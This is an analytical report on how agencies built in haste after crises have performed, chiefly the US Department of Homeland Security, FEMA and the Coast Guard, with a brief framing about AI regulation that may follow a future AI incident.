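# How agencies created in haste after crises have performed, and what this suggests for AI

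## How agencies are created after a crisis and how their performance can be judged

A post-crisis agency is a body that governments or companies create, merge or rebuild in response to a recent disaster or shock, under pressure to act quickly. A prominent example is the US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Others followed bank failures, an oil-rig blowout, a nuclear accident and a pandemic.

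The record of these bodies matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because strong AI rules may also come only after a shock. In a March 2026 report, Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, argued that only a significant disruption is likely to break the deadlock over global AI governance. That disruption might be a warning shot, meaning an AI incident that shows a serious danger without itself being a catastrophe. If serious regulation does come only after such an incident, will the institutions that governments then build in haste perform well?

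### The policy window

The best-known account of why a law can pass in one month and not in another comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three largely independent streams in politics. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine solutions. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood. When the streams meet, a policy window opens, and for a short time laws can pass that could not pass before. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, stress the role of "policy entrepreneurs" in bringing the streams together. They invest time, energy and money in a favored solution and connect it to whatever problem has the public's attention.

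A disaster alone does not create an opportunity for new policy. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé 2026) reviews the research that followed Kingdon, including Thomas Birkland's 1998 finding that the effect of a shock depends on the field it strikes. The effect is greater where the public already takes an interest, where the causes and harms are clear, and where organized groups are ready to mobilize. Later scholars distinguished getting a proposal onto the agenda from getting it adopted, and the American bank rescue of 2008 illustrates the difference. The Treasury asked Congress for some $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with open-ended discretion over how to spend it. Posner and Vermeule recount that the House of Representatives rejected the plan on September 29, and that Congress passed a statute only after stock markets fell sharply.

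Policy windows close when the problem seems fixed, a key person leaves, or no single proposal wins out, according to the summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge that critics have faulted Kingdon's framework for loose definitions. Because of this, and because a window is easier to recognize after a law has passed, the framework is better at explaining past reforms than at predicting the next one.

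### How haste changes design

A short window leaves little time for drafting and planning. Britain has extreme examples, although most reorganizations there follow elections and reshuffles rather than disasters. In 2007 the official Ian Watmore had four days' notice to set up a Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills. He recalls in *A word on 'machinery of government' changes* that it opened with a £20 billion budget and good policy officials but "absolutely nothing else" to support its five ministers. *Reorganising central government* (2010), a review by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, found that only a quarter of arm's-length bodies (public bodies that ministers do not run directly) had a project plan before they announced a reorganization. Departments generally had none because they got too little notice.

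Haste also gives symbolism more weight. After a shock, voters want to see action, and a new agency is easy to see. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) examines the founding of the Department of Homeland Security and lists politicians' motives for creating agencies. These include appearing active on a prominent issue, pleasing organized interests, tilting the agency's later decisions in a chosen direction and, "perhaps more occasionally", solving the problem.

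Politicians and lobbies fight over an agency's structure because where it sits, who appoints its head and what procedures it must follow all help determine who will control it. The political scientist Terry Moe found that the structure of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission served as "a means of political attack and defense" and not as a means to effectiveness. His account of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, also quoted in Brown's notes on *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, is similar: labor unions imposed awkward devices to force the agency to act, while business fragmented its organization. Neither agency was created in a few weeks, so haste does not explain this bargaining. A crisis does change the balance of power, however. Cohen and colleagues argue that it weakens organized interests and makes politicians bargain in front of an attentive public, but also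 that politicians use the occasion to pursue aims in unrelated fields.

Legislators in a hurry reach for text that already exists. gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on preparing AI policy before a crisis, gives three examples:

- The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier.
- The PATRIOT Act of 2001 rested on surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support.
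- A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.

The essay uses these cases to support a hypothesis, so they are not a representative sample of crisis laws. They do fit Kingdon's account, in which solutions exist before the problems they are applied to. A proposal drafted before a crisis has usually had more thought than one written hastily afterwards, but its drafters had an earlier problem in mind, so it may suit the new one poorly.

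A good argument for haste is that a government that insists on a careful design may miss its chance to act and end up with no agency. The argument against haste is that mistakes last. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* warns that institutional changes tend to become entrenched, however hastily politicians made them. How much this matters depends on whether legislators fix the design after the emergency.

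### Five ways of building

An agency's structure continues to affect it long after its founding. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, conclude that structure can influence how a regulator behaves and performs, down to the level of individual employees. Founders in a hurry have five main structures to choose from.

Governments can merge existing agencies, as the US Congress did when it combined 22 of them in the Department of Homeland Security. A merger gives the new department staff and legal powers immediately, but it also brings together incompatible pay scales, computer systems and working habits. Governments can also split an agency whose tasks conflict. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster of 2010, the US government broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had both collected revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety.

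Founding a new regulator avoids an inherited culture but means hiring staff and writing procedures from scratch. Congress founded the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors, after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. An industry can also found its own body, as American nuclear operators did after the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, when they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards and inspect plants. Such a body needs no statute and can start quickly, but it depends on money from the companies it inspects.

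The remaining option is to turn an existing organization into a new one with a larger task. After the 2008 crash, governments replaced the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, with the Financial Stability Board. Chatham House concludes from the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms and rarely create them from scratch. Three cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the report is mainly about international cooperation, where creating new institutions is especially hard.

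### Transition cost, mission displacement and regulatory capture

Transition cost is the money, staff time and lost output that go into creating or merging an agency, as distinct from its running cost. The National Audit Office put the gross cost of 51 British reorganizations between 2005 and 2009 at £780 million, or about £15 million each, and called the estimate incomplete. *Creating and dismantling government departments*, a 2019 report from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, also estimates £15 million for a new department, but adds as much as £34 million for lost productivity. The larger figure assumes that a fifth of the staff work 20 percent less productively for ten months, according to Dunton (2025) in the magazine *Civil Service World*. These are rough estimates for ordinary policy departments, and a very large merger could cost far more.

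Mission displacement is the weakening of an agency's older tasks when its leaders prioritize a new one. The US Coast Guard, which guards ports but also polices oil spills and fishing, is a clear case. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) reports that the hours it spent on environmental protection fell by 64 percent from their level before September 11. The Coast Guard was already reporting this drop as it moved into the Department of Homeland Security, so the first cause was the rush to counter terrorism, not the merger. Cuéllar argues that the new department then made the shift harder to reverse.

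Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees rather than those of the public. Lobbying alone is not capture. Cuéllar describes how cruise lines made political contributions and worked to rein in Coast Guard enforcement. This pressure would amount to capture only if the Coast Guard gave way at the public's expense. Capture is less likely right after a disaster, when the industry is on the defensive and the public is watching, than years later, when the public has usually moved on but the industry still deals with its regulator regularly. An early assessment of a new agency can therefore miss capture that develops later.

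### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Evaluators distinguish between inputs, outputs and outcomes. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to evaluating policy, defines inputs as the resources and activities that go into a program, outputs as what the program delivers, and outcomes as the results. For an airport screening agency, the inputs include money and officers, the outputs are screened passengers and bags, and the outcome that matters is fewer attacks on aircraft.

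Agencies fill their annual reports with inputs and outputs because these are easy to count, but a busy agency may prevent nothing. Some measures come closer to showing whether an agency prevents harm. In a covert test, for example, undercover inspectors try to get a banned item past security staff. The result shows whether screening could catch a weapon that day, but not how many attackers screening has deterred.

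Many agencies are also harder to evaluate because they never define success. The National Audit Office found that no British department had set measures to track the benefits meant to justify its reorganization, so none could show that the benefits outweighed the costs.

### Reading the record when disasters are rare

Suppose a disaster has a 1-in-20 chance of happening in any year, independently of other years. The government creates an agency to prevent it, and ten years pass without a disaster. If the agency did nothing useful, the chance of ten quiet years was 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. If the agency halved the yearly risk to 1 in 40, the chance was about 78 percent. Because ten quiet years are likely either way, an observer who began with even odds between "useless" and "halved the risk" should now think there is only about a 56 percent chance that the agency halved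 the risk.

A disaster is stronger evidence, but it is not conclusive. The probability of at least one disaster in ten years is 40 percent under a useless agency and 22 percent under one that has halved the risk. After such a decade, the same observer should still give the agency about a 36 percent chance of having halved the risk. Ruling out the old 1-in-20 risk at the usual 95 percent confidence level would take 59 years without a disaster. Evaluators of safety agencies therefore look at near misses, inspection findings and smaller accidents, which happen often enough to be counted. These measures help only if they rise and fall with the risk of the large disaster.

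For smaller accidents, regression to the mean makes an agency's performance hard to judge. An industry might average ten serious accidents a year, with chance alone moving the count between about four and sixteen in most years. If the government founds an agency after a year with sixteen accidents and nothing else changes, the next year's count will be lower about 19 times out of 20, even if the agency has no effect. The expected count is ten, a fall of more than a third. Governments tend to create agencies after unusually bad years, so many new agencies will seem to succeed at first. Comparing the new figures with an average of several earlier years removes much of this error. But that comparison can also mislead if the bad year reflected a real rise in danger, because the earlier average would then be too low an estimate of the accidents to expect without the agency.

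### The counterfactual

All these difficulties come from not knowing what would have happened if the agency had not been created or reorganized. The *Magenta Book* warns evaluators that broader trends, coincidence and other policies can also affect an outcome. After a disaster, several of these influences change at once. Frightened companies tighten their own procedures, insurers raise prices, and legislators pass other rules unrelated to the new agency.

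A judgment about haste also depends on what the agency is compared with. A new agency may do better than no agency but worse than the old one would have done with more money and staff, or than the new one would have done after another year of design work. Critics and defenders of a post-crisis agency often fail to address each other's arguments because they compare it with different alternatives.

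A country has only one national agency of each kind, so a controlled experiment is usually impossible. The *Magenta Book* suggests other methods for such situations, including process tracing, which tests a proposed chain of causes against the details of a single case. For a drilling regulator, an evaluator might ask whether inspectors found a faulty valve, whether the operator replaced it because of the inspection, and whether the old valve would have failed. Such evidence can strongly support the claim that an agency contributed to safety, but it cannot reliably show how much.

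### Slow starts and lasting failure

New agencies nearly always disappoint at first. The Institute for Government, quoted in The Independent, remarked that a prime minister can announce a department on a Friday and expect it to exist on Monday, but that it will not run at full capacity for months or even years. Poor early results are therefore weak evidence of a bad design. The better test is whether the problems shrink as staff settle in and systems start to work.

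Two British mergers from the same decade show the difference. HM Revenue and Customs, formed from two tax departments in 2005, still had distinct internal cultures almost two decades later. But the head of the senior civil servants' union told Dunton that it was one of the successful reorganizations, because the two departments' work overlapped and there was a strong reason to merge them. Watmore's Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills closed after two years, before it had finished aligning its employees' pay. More time would have solved that problem, but it would not have given the department a better reason to exist. The Institute for Government traces the department's creation largely to the prime minister's wish to find a cabinet post for an ally.

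A slow start can still do serious damage, because the next emergency may arrive before the agency is ready. Britain merged its foreign and aid ministries in 2020, and the work took more than two years. During that time, Kabul fell to the Taliban and Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Dunton, computer problems from the merger hampered Britain's response to both.

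## The Department of Homeland Security: its design and its effect on the agencies it absorbed

Before September 11, 2001, two commissions had studied American defenses against terrorism and recommended different ways to organize them. The Gilmore Commission, which began work in 1999, concluded in December 2000 that federal counterterrorism programs were "fragmented, uncoordinated, and politically unaccountable". It proposed a White House office with powers set by statute. It also wanted one powerful committee in each chamber of Congress to override the 88 committees and subcommittees that shared oversight of these programs. The Hart-Rudman Commission proposed a new cabinet department in 2001. Perrow (2006) recounts in *The Disaster after 9/11* that the government did little to reorganize itself before the attacks.

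President George W. Bush began with a smaller change than either plan proposed, creating an Office of Homeland Security by executive order four weeks after the attacks. Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, and about fifty staff would coordinate the existing agencies. Ridge soon complained that he had to clear everything with the White House chief of staff. According to the public administration scholar Paul Light, in *The Homeland Security Hash* (2007), Ridge decided that the office was too weak and began arguing for combining the agencies that handled customs, immigration and border patrols. He found no allies in the administration, and Vice President Dick Cheney dismissed calls for a new department as "big government".

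Senate Democrats acted before the White House did. In the spring of 2002, a Senate committee recommended a cabinet department focused mainly on border security. With midterm elections due in November, the White House did not want to leave the issue to its opponents, so it decided to design a bigger merger. Five aides, who called themselves the G-5, drew up the plan in secret within weeks. They started with the eight agencies in the Senate bill and searched the federal organization manual for more. One of them, Richard Falkenrath, phoned a friend to ask which research laboratory might fit. The friend named the nuclear laboratory at Livermore, and they ended the call without discussing the choice further.

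Secrecy kept the affected agencies from fighting to keep their responsibilities, but it also excluded people who knew the agencies' work. Falkenrath recalled that when the group first met congressional staff, every staffer raised something the group had missed. The plan included no policy planning unit and no chief intelligence officer, and the department got both only in 2005.

Bush announced the plan on June 6, 2002. Four days later the journalist Anne Laurent wrote that it was "almost certainly doomed to fail", a prediction that Government Executive's *Failure Foretold* (2005) reprinted. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25, and the department opened in March 2003 with 22 agencies and about 180,000 employees. It started in a Navy building, where some offices had no telephones for weeks.

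### Why the merger grew so large

Electoral rivalry largely explains why Bush changed his mind. The paper *The Creation of the Department of Homeland Security* argues that the White House took over the Senate Democrats' plan because it wanted to rally Republican voters in the midterms. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser whom Perrow cites, similarly says that Congress was going to create an unwieldy department anyway, and that the White House did not want the law to carry the name of its sponsor, Joseph Lieberman, the Democrats' vice-presidential candidate in 2000.

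Rivalry only partly explains why the president's plan went so far beyond the Senate's. Cohen and colleagues argue that Bush also wanted to change domestic policies unrelated to terrorism. In their account, moving an agency into the new department and giving it security duties without extra money forces it to take staff and equipment from its older tasks, or "legacy mandates". Environmental and safety enforcement then shrinks without the president having to ask Congress to repeal a popular law.

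Cohen and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence. First, the administration pressed for the largest possible department although some of its aides had identified security risks in the merger. Second, legislators and agency employees recognized at the time that the merger threatened older tasks. Third, the White House promised that the department would need no new money, while considering whether to include agencies as far from its purpose as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Cohen and colleagues see similar bids for presidential control in Franklin Roosevelt's Federal Security Agency and Jimmy Carter's Energy Department. Perrow reports that the White House objected when a senior House Republican redrafted the bill to keep natural disasters as the main task of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which fits their case.

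None of this proves intent, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how far Bush and his advisers consciously schemed. Light's account suggests simpler motives. The G-5 had instructions to consider everything, and the White House considered a bigger merger a better one. The administration had mocked big government, so it also had an obvious reason to promise that its department would cost nothing extra. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the president's bill in 2002 because it would cost at least $7 billion less through 2007 than the Senate's. Bush also resisted a merger for months, which he had little reason to do if he saw it as a way to weaken regulation, although he may have noticed the opportunity only after the Senate forced him to act. The theory is more convincing about effects than about motives, since agencies with new duties and no new money would have to cut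 something whatever the White House wanted.

### Perrow's case against central control

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied organizational failure, objected to the form of the department more than to the motives behind it. He compared three designs:

- **White House coordination.** A presidential assistant directs the existing agencies, as Ridge had tried to do.
- **Power sharing.** A statute gives a White House office its authority, as the Gilmore Commission proposed, so the president and Congress both control it.
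- **A cabinet department.** The agencies move under one secretary, and congressional committees keep much of their hold on budgets and staffing.

Perrow thought the first design was the most promising. In his view, orders from the top can coordinate a small organization whose members do similar work, but not one that deals with fisheries, floods, animal diseases and border crossings. He thought leaders of such a varied system should make their aims clear, ensure that information circulates and leave most decisions to the specialists.

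Perrow concluded that agencies learn to cooperate through joint exercises and personal contact, which merging them does not provide. His best evidence comes from the anthrax letters of 2001, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needed the FBI's help but had no established links with it. One health official got through only because she had befriended an FBI agent at an unrelated conference a year earlier. The merger also left out the FBI and the CIA, whose failure to share information had been a main reason for reform. The administration announced that 795 people from the FBI's cybersecurity office would transfer to the new department, but only 22 did.

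The weakness in Perrow's case is that Bush had tried White House coordination for nine months with little result. Perrow blamed the president's lack of interest, but a design that works only under an exceptionally committed president may fail under the next one. Perrow also argued that a decentralized response suits a decentralized enemy, while admitting that supporters of this idea had no compelling theory behind it. And he judged the department after three years, although he cited research that private mergers take five to seven years to work. He was more convincing when he argued that the government could have improved border and airline security without a merger. Congress had created the Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, a year before it passed the Homeland Security Act.

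The two accounts disagree about who gained power. Cohen and colleagues emphasize the president's gains, while Perrow first calls Congress the clear winner and then concedes the result was less clear. Both are partly right, because the new secretary could redirect the agencies' work, but the old congressional committees still oversaw the agencies. On either account, the agencies' older tasks were likely to suffer.

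### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

FEMA, which coordinates federal help after disasters, became an independent agency in 1979. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, FEMA rose to cabinet level and its director reported to the president, according to 2006 testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2003, FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security.

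Opponents of the move had predicted its effects. Perrow quotes a report from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which warned that a merged FEMA might become good at handling terrorism but would probably get worse at handling natural disasters. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and FEMA responded late.

According to Light, FEMA had been weakening in several ways before the storm. Three years of cuts to pay for counterterrorism had reduced its funding for natural disasters, and dozens of experienced executives had left. Inexperienced political appointees ran the agency under Michael Brown, who had previously worked for a horse association. It no longer had direct access to the White House. Weeks before the storm, Secretary Michael Chertoff had also taken away its responsibility for disaster preparedness, and it lost important connections to state and local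 officials as a result.

The merger caused the loss of access and gave Chertoff the power to remove preparedness from FEMA. The budget cuts, however, came from the government putting terrorism first everywhere. Brown could have been appointed without the merger, since presidents can appoint inexperienced people to independent agencies too. Independence had not protected FEMA's work on natural disasters in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's first appointee downgraded that work in favor of preparing for nuclear attack.

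The political scientist Donald Kettl told the U.S. Senate in June 2006 that the problem was "not structural". He saw no evidence that FEMA had recently performed substantially better on its own. In *Additional Views* on the Senate's Katrina report, three Democratic senators, Akaka, Lautenberg and Pryor, said FEMA was more effective as an independent agency. FEMA came near the top of a magazine's management ratings of federal agencies shortly before the merger, which gives the senators' view some support. But good management ratings do not show that the independent FEMA could have coped with Katrina.

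The Coast Guard joined the same department as FEMA, under the same secretary, yet after Katrina it rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans, according to a newspaper report that Cuéllar cites. It had entered the department intact, while FEMA had lost money, senior staff and part of its job. Joining the department was therefore not enough to ruin an agency's emergency response, and what the department's leaders did to FEMA after the merger probably mattered more.

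Congress reversed some of the damage in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The act returned responsibility for preparedness to FEMA and restored its direct access to the president, but kept FEMA inside the department. Richard Skinner, the department's inspector general, told a House subcommittee that the act had strengthened FEMA (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2009). Lieberman credited the act with FEMA's success in recent disasters in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Support for Keeping FEMA in DHS Grows*, though he had a stake in that conclusion as a founder of the department.

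FEMA's later performance varied even though its position within the department stayed the same. Its response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012 won wide praise. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, FEMA ran short of staff and supplies, as its officials acknowledged in a review the following year. The comparison is imperfect because Maria hit an island with a fragile power grid, which made the response harder. Still, FEMA's position in the department cannot explain the difference between the two responses.

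### The Coast Guard's older work

The Coast Guard allows a better test of whether some missions displaced others, because it records the hours its boats, cutters and aircraft spend on each. The Homeland Security Act lists five security missions and six non-security missions, including search and rescue, marine safety and fisheries protection. It forbids the secretary to reduce any of the eleven substantially.

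Besides the drop in environmental protection, Cuéllar reports that hours spent on marine safety initially fell by 43 percent, and hours spent protecting fisheries and other marine life fell by a third. Later figures look different. The table uses data from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012). The table's hours for earlier years are calculated from the review's percentages.

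| | Yearly average in the two years before September 11 | Fiscal year 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-security hours | about 298,000 | 328,008 | up 10% |
| Security hours | about 186,000 | 355,586 | up 91% |
| Non-security share of all hours | 62% | 48% | down 14 points |

By 2011 the Coast Guard spent a smaller share of its time on its older missions than before the attacks, but more hours. Those missions could recover because total hours had grown by about 40 percent. The totals also cast doubt on a figure in Cuéllar's paper, which puts the rise in security hours by 2005 at 1,200 percent. If that figure covered all security missions, they would have taken some 2.4 million hours, more than three times what the Coast Guard logged for all its work in 2008. The figure may describe a single mission, such as port security.

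Some losses don't show up in the totals. Drug interdiction counts as a security mission under the act, yet Perrow reports that the Coast Guard's effort on it fell by 60 percent after the attacks. Counterterrorism therefore displaced other security work as well. Vessel and aircraft hours also leave out much of what inspectors and rule-writers do. Cuéllar found that spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. The inspector general also did not verify the Coast Guard's data.

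Other records confirm that the shift began before the merger. Marine Link's *DHS Review of USCG Mission Performance* (2009) notes that 2008 was the seventh year in a row in which security took more hours than other work. The first was therefore fiscal year 2002, which ended before Congress passed the Homeland Security Act. The Coast Guard's output of safety and environmental rules also began to fall before the merger, from about 3.8 a year in the later Clinton years to 2.6 in Bush's first two years, and then to 2 after the move.

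Even if the merger prolonged the displacement, additional resources later reversed the fall in total non-security hours. This fits poorly with Cohen and colleagues' theory that the White House wanted to deprive the Coast Guard's older missions of resources, since it had not done so by 2011, at least as measured in hours. The White House could still have tried and failed, because Congress had written protections into the act and the promise of no new money did not last.

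### The case for the department

Light, a severe critic, thought in 2007 that it was too early to call the merger a failure. He credited the department with gains in border security and progress on "fusion centers", where state and local police combine their information with federal intelligence. The department had also regained some of the productivity its components lost at the start.

Alejandro Mayorkas, who led the department under President Joe Biden, said in *Has Homeland Security kept up with its mission?* (Pazzanese, 2026) that the country was safer than in 2001 because the government had better tools and its agencies coordinated better with one another, with state and local authorities and with foreign governments. But he was crediting the whole federal government, including agencies outside the department. The absence of another attack on the scale of September 11 does not show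 that the department made the country safer either, since such attacks were very rare before it existed.

A better argument for keeping the department is that breaking it up would be disruptive. In 2009 Skinner concluded that removing FEMA would cause "considerable upheaval" for both FEMA and the department, according to Government Executive's *Moving FEMA out of Homeland Security could pose risks* (2009). He also found that leadership mattered more than structure, and that FEMA benefited from the department's resources. The original merger could still have been a mistake, because leaving FEMA alone in 2003 would not have required a second reorganization.

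### The 2026 proposals to break it up

Both libertarians and conservatives have called for abolishing the department. *Abolish the Department of Homeland Security* (Rittgers, 2011), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued for doing so. Project 2025, the conservative Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump administration, also proposed dismantling the department, as The Fulcrum reported.

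By 2026 the main complaint concerned immigration enforcement. Jeh Johnson, who led the department from 2013 to 2017, had warned Congress in written testimony that immigration had overwhelmed its leaders, and he feared that it excluded their other missions (Johnson, 2021). Rosenzweig (2026), in *The Changing Face of the Department of Homeland Security*, describes a move from hunting al-Qaeda to hunting immigrants. Immigration enforcement now risked displacing counterterrorism, which had itself displaced other tasks in 2002. A later secretary could use the powers that had turned many agencies toward terrorism to turn them toward something else.

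In January 2026 federal agents shot and killed two protesters in Minneapolis. Soon afterwards Johnson called the department "outdated" in a talk covered by Harvard Magazine's *Former Homeland Security Chief Says ICE and CBP Have "Lost Their Way"*. He argued that terrorism now also came from within the country, and proposed a department of public safety that would keep Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection but reform them. On the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, he went further in *Homeland Security 25 Years Later* (Johnson, 2026), where he wrote that the department had been flawed from the start.

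Representative Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, announced a more far-reaching proposal, the Reimagining Safety Act, on September 23, 2026. It would abolish both immigration enforcement agencies and create a department of community safety. According to *Legislation proposed to dismantle DHS, divert funding* (Talamonti, 2026), it would also return the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration to the Department of Transportation, where both had been before 2003. Ramirez says the plan would free at least $150 billion for local programs. The chairman of the Illinois Republican Party objected that it would not protect the country from terrorists.

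Johnson's plan would keep a large department and give it a new central purpose, so Perrow's objection to central control would still apply. Ramirez's plan would make several components more independent, but someone would again have to coordinate them, the problem the Gilmore Commission identified in 2000.

In 2025 President Donald Trump spoke of phasing out FEMA and leaving more disaster work to the states. Cameron Hamilton, its acting head, lost his job that May after telling Congress that FEMA should survive, but by June 2026 he was Trump's nominee to run it. A bipartisan House bill introduced in 2025 would make FEMA an independent, cabinet-level agency again. The response to Hurricane Katrina suggests that independence would help most if FEMA also kept its preparedness work, experienced managers and enough money for natural disasters. Without them, FEMA would go through the disruption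 of leaving the department and still be weak.

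## The Department of Homeland Security: management, morale and congressional oversight

The Department of Homeland Security has existed for more than twenty years, and for nearly all of that time auditors have examined it and its staff have been surveyed. It solved some of the merger's problems within about a decade and has made halting progress on others. It still depends on Congress, which never reorganized itself to match the new department.

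### The High-Risk List

Every two years, GAO publishes a High-Risk List of federal activities that are especially vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or that need an overhaul. It added the department's transformation in January 2003, about two months before the department opened, so the listing was a forecast that the merger would be difficult. Currie (2025), in *Department of Homeland Security*, told a House subcommittee that GAO made the listing because 22 agencies had to become one and several brought major management problems with them.

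GAO judges each area on five criteria, and an area normally has to meet all of them to leave the list:

- leadership commitment, meaning that senior officials support the work
- capacity, meaning enough people, money and equipment to do it
- an action plan that sets out the remedies
- monitoring of whether the plan is working
- demonstrated progress in fixing the problems

In 2010 GAO and the department agreed on 30 results that would show the merger was working. These fell into five areas: personnel, purchasing, information technology (IT), finance and the integration of management across the components. By 2023 the department had improved enough for GAO to narrow the listing to IT and finance.

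According to GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025), the department now meets the criteria for leadership commitment, action plan and monitoring, and partly meets those for capacity and progress. Officials can meet the first three largely through attention and planning, but the other two require money and working systems. By September 2024 the department had achieved five of its six IT goals but only two of its eight financial goals.

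In 2025 GAO also added federal disaster assistance to the list. FEMA is central to that work, but more than 30 federal bodies share it, under different rules and deadlines. The 2002 merger brought only some of them together. FEMA is short of staff. Currie reported that only 9 percent of FEMA's disaster workforce was available when Hurricane Milton approached Florida in October 2024, because the rest were busy with earlier disasters.

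The department had 459 open GAO recommendations in March 2025. By July 2026 it had 507 in public reports alone, 39 of which GAO considered a priority, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). These totals make the department look worse than it is, because any large department that auditors examine constantly will accumulate many recommendations. The department had carried out 86 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77 percent for the government as a whole, so a general refusal to listen to auditors does not easily explain its remaining problems.

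### Twenty years of personnel software

The department's attempt to unify its personnel systems shows why integration took so long. The merged agencies used different software to hire, train and pay people, and in 2003 the department began a program to replace it with shared systems. By 2010 the program had made little progress, partly because the agencies did not coordinate with headquarters or commit to it. The deputy secretary then barred agencies from buying or improving personnel systems without headquarters' approval.

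A new blueprint followed in 2011, with 15 goals and 77 projects. One goal was to simplify hiring, which passed through so many systems and offices that it delayed the department's response to emergencies. Nearly all the goals had deadlines in or before June 2015. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2025), the department had met one goal by early 2016 and three by 2020, when it abandoned the list. Those three were to track performance measures, set up working groups across the components and create a procedure for vetting new projects. All three concerned how the program was run, and none replaced an old system.

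Five new goals replaced the 15, and the department partly met two before it stopped working toward them around 2022. Two more goals were still drafts in April 2025. GAO estimates that the program cost at least $262 million from fiscal year 2005 to 2023. By GAO's yearly figures, it cost about $125 million before the 2011 blueprint took effect, $100 million in the decade of the 15 goals, and $37 million afterwards.

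The training system was one of the worst failures. In November 2022 the department launched DHSLearning to replace ten overlapping systems. Only headquarters and three of the nine main components adopted it. It crashed six months after its launch, and the department lost data because the vendor had set up the backups incorrectly. The department shut it down in June 2023 without retiring any of the ten older systems.

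Officials now estimate that the department has 89 personnel systems, but they have not checked the figure. Customs and Border Protection, ICE and the Secret Service are each working on their own complete system, the approach the deputy secretary rejected in 2010. The department has made some progress. It finished introducing a new timekeeping system in March 2025.

GAO puts much of the blame on poor management. For example, the department had no cost data for 28 of the program's 49 projects, so it could not fully measure what it was getting for its money. Incentives probably mattered too. A component that gives up a working system bears the disruption, while much of the benefit goes to headquarters, which gets consistent data on the whole workforce.

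A transition cost of $262 million over 19 years is small compared with a yearly budget of about $60 billion. Slow hiring and duplicated work may have cost more. But most of the duplication came from the original agencies, which would probably have kept separate systems if Congress had not merged them. So the program is better evidence that the merger failed to deliver expected savings than that it made personnel management worse.

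### Finance, purchasing and the headquarters

The department has twice failed to build a single financial system, first in fiscal years 2004 to 2006 and again in 2007 to 2011. It then changed course and let components modernize separately or in small groups. GAO's *Financial Management Systems* (2026) gives the position of the three current projects:

| Project | Estimated cost | Position in early 2026 |
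|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard, Transportation Security Administration and a small office that counters weapons of mass destruction | $526 million | Declared fully operational in August 2025, with limitations |
| FEMA | $853 million | First version due in fiscal year 2027 |
| ICE and the components that use its financial services | No estimate yet | ICE due to start in October 2028 |

The department may soon return to its original idea of a single financial system. After President Trump issued an order in March 2025 to consolidate financial systems across government, officials began planning a single system for FEMA, ICE and Customs and Border Protection, which the other components would join later. If Congress took up the 2026 proposals to break up the department, that system would also have to be separated.

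Even with its old systems, the department received its first clean audit opinion for fiscal year 2013, ten years after it opened, and has had one every year since. This is an achievement for a department assembled in haste, and the much older Department of Defense has never received one.

A clean opinion means that auditors consider the financial statements reliable. Auditors give a separate opinion on internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors and unauthorized changes. The department has never passed this part of the audit. For fiscal year 2024, auditors found weaknesses in how it controlled access to financial data and reviewed accounting entries. An organization with weak controls can still produce sound yearly accounts if its staff find and correct the errors, but it remains more exposed to mistakes. The department hopes to pass the audit of its controls for fiscal year 2027.

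The department's purchases of ships, aircraft, scanners and software have also cost more than planned. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) examines 27 major programs, 19 of which had approved goals for cost, schedule and performance. Projected costs for the 19 had risen by $11.4 billion, or 26 percent, since the department first set those goals. Yet in September 2025 all but one of them, the Coast Guard's Offshore Patrol Cutter, were meeting their goals. This was possible because the department had revised the goals of 15 programs, some several times.

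The merger is not an obvious cause of these overruns, because GAO also lists weapons buying at the Department of Defense as high-risk and has listed NASA's purchasing since 1990. Homeland Security has recently weakened its own oversight of purchasing, one of the areas where it had improved enough for GAO to narrow its high-risk listing in 2023. In October 2025 the department dissolved the office that supervised major programs, then restored at least part of it by May 2026. Eight programs also lost a fifth or more of their staff during fiscal year 2025.

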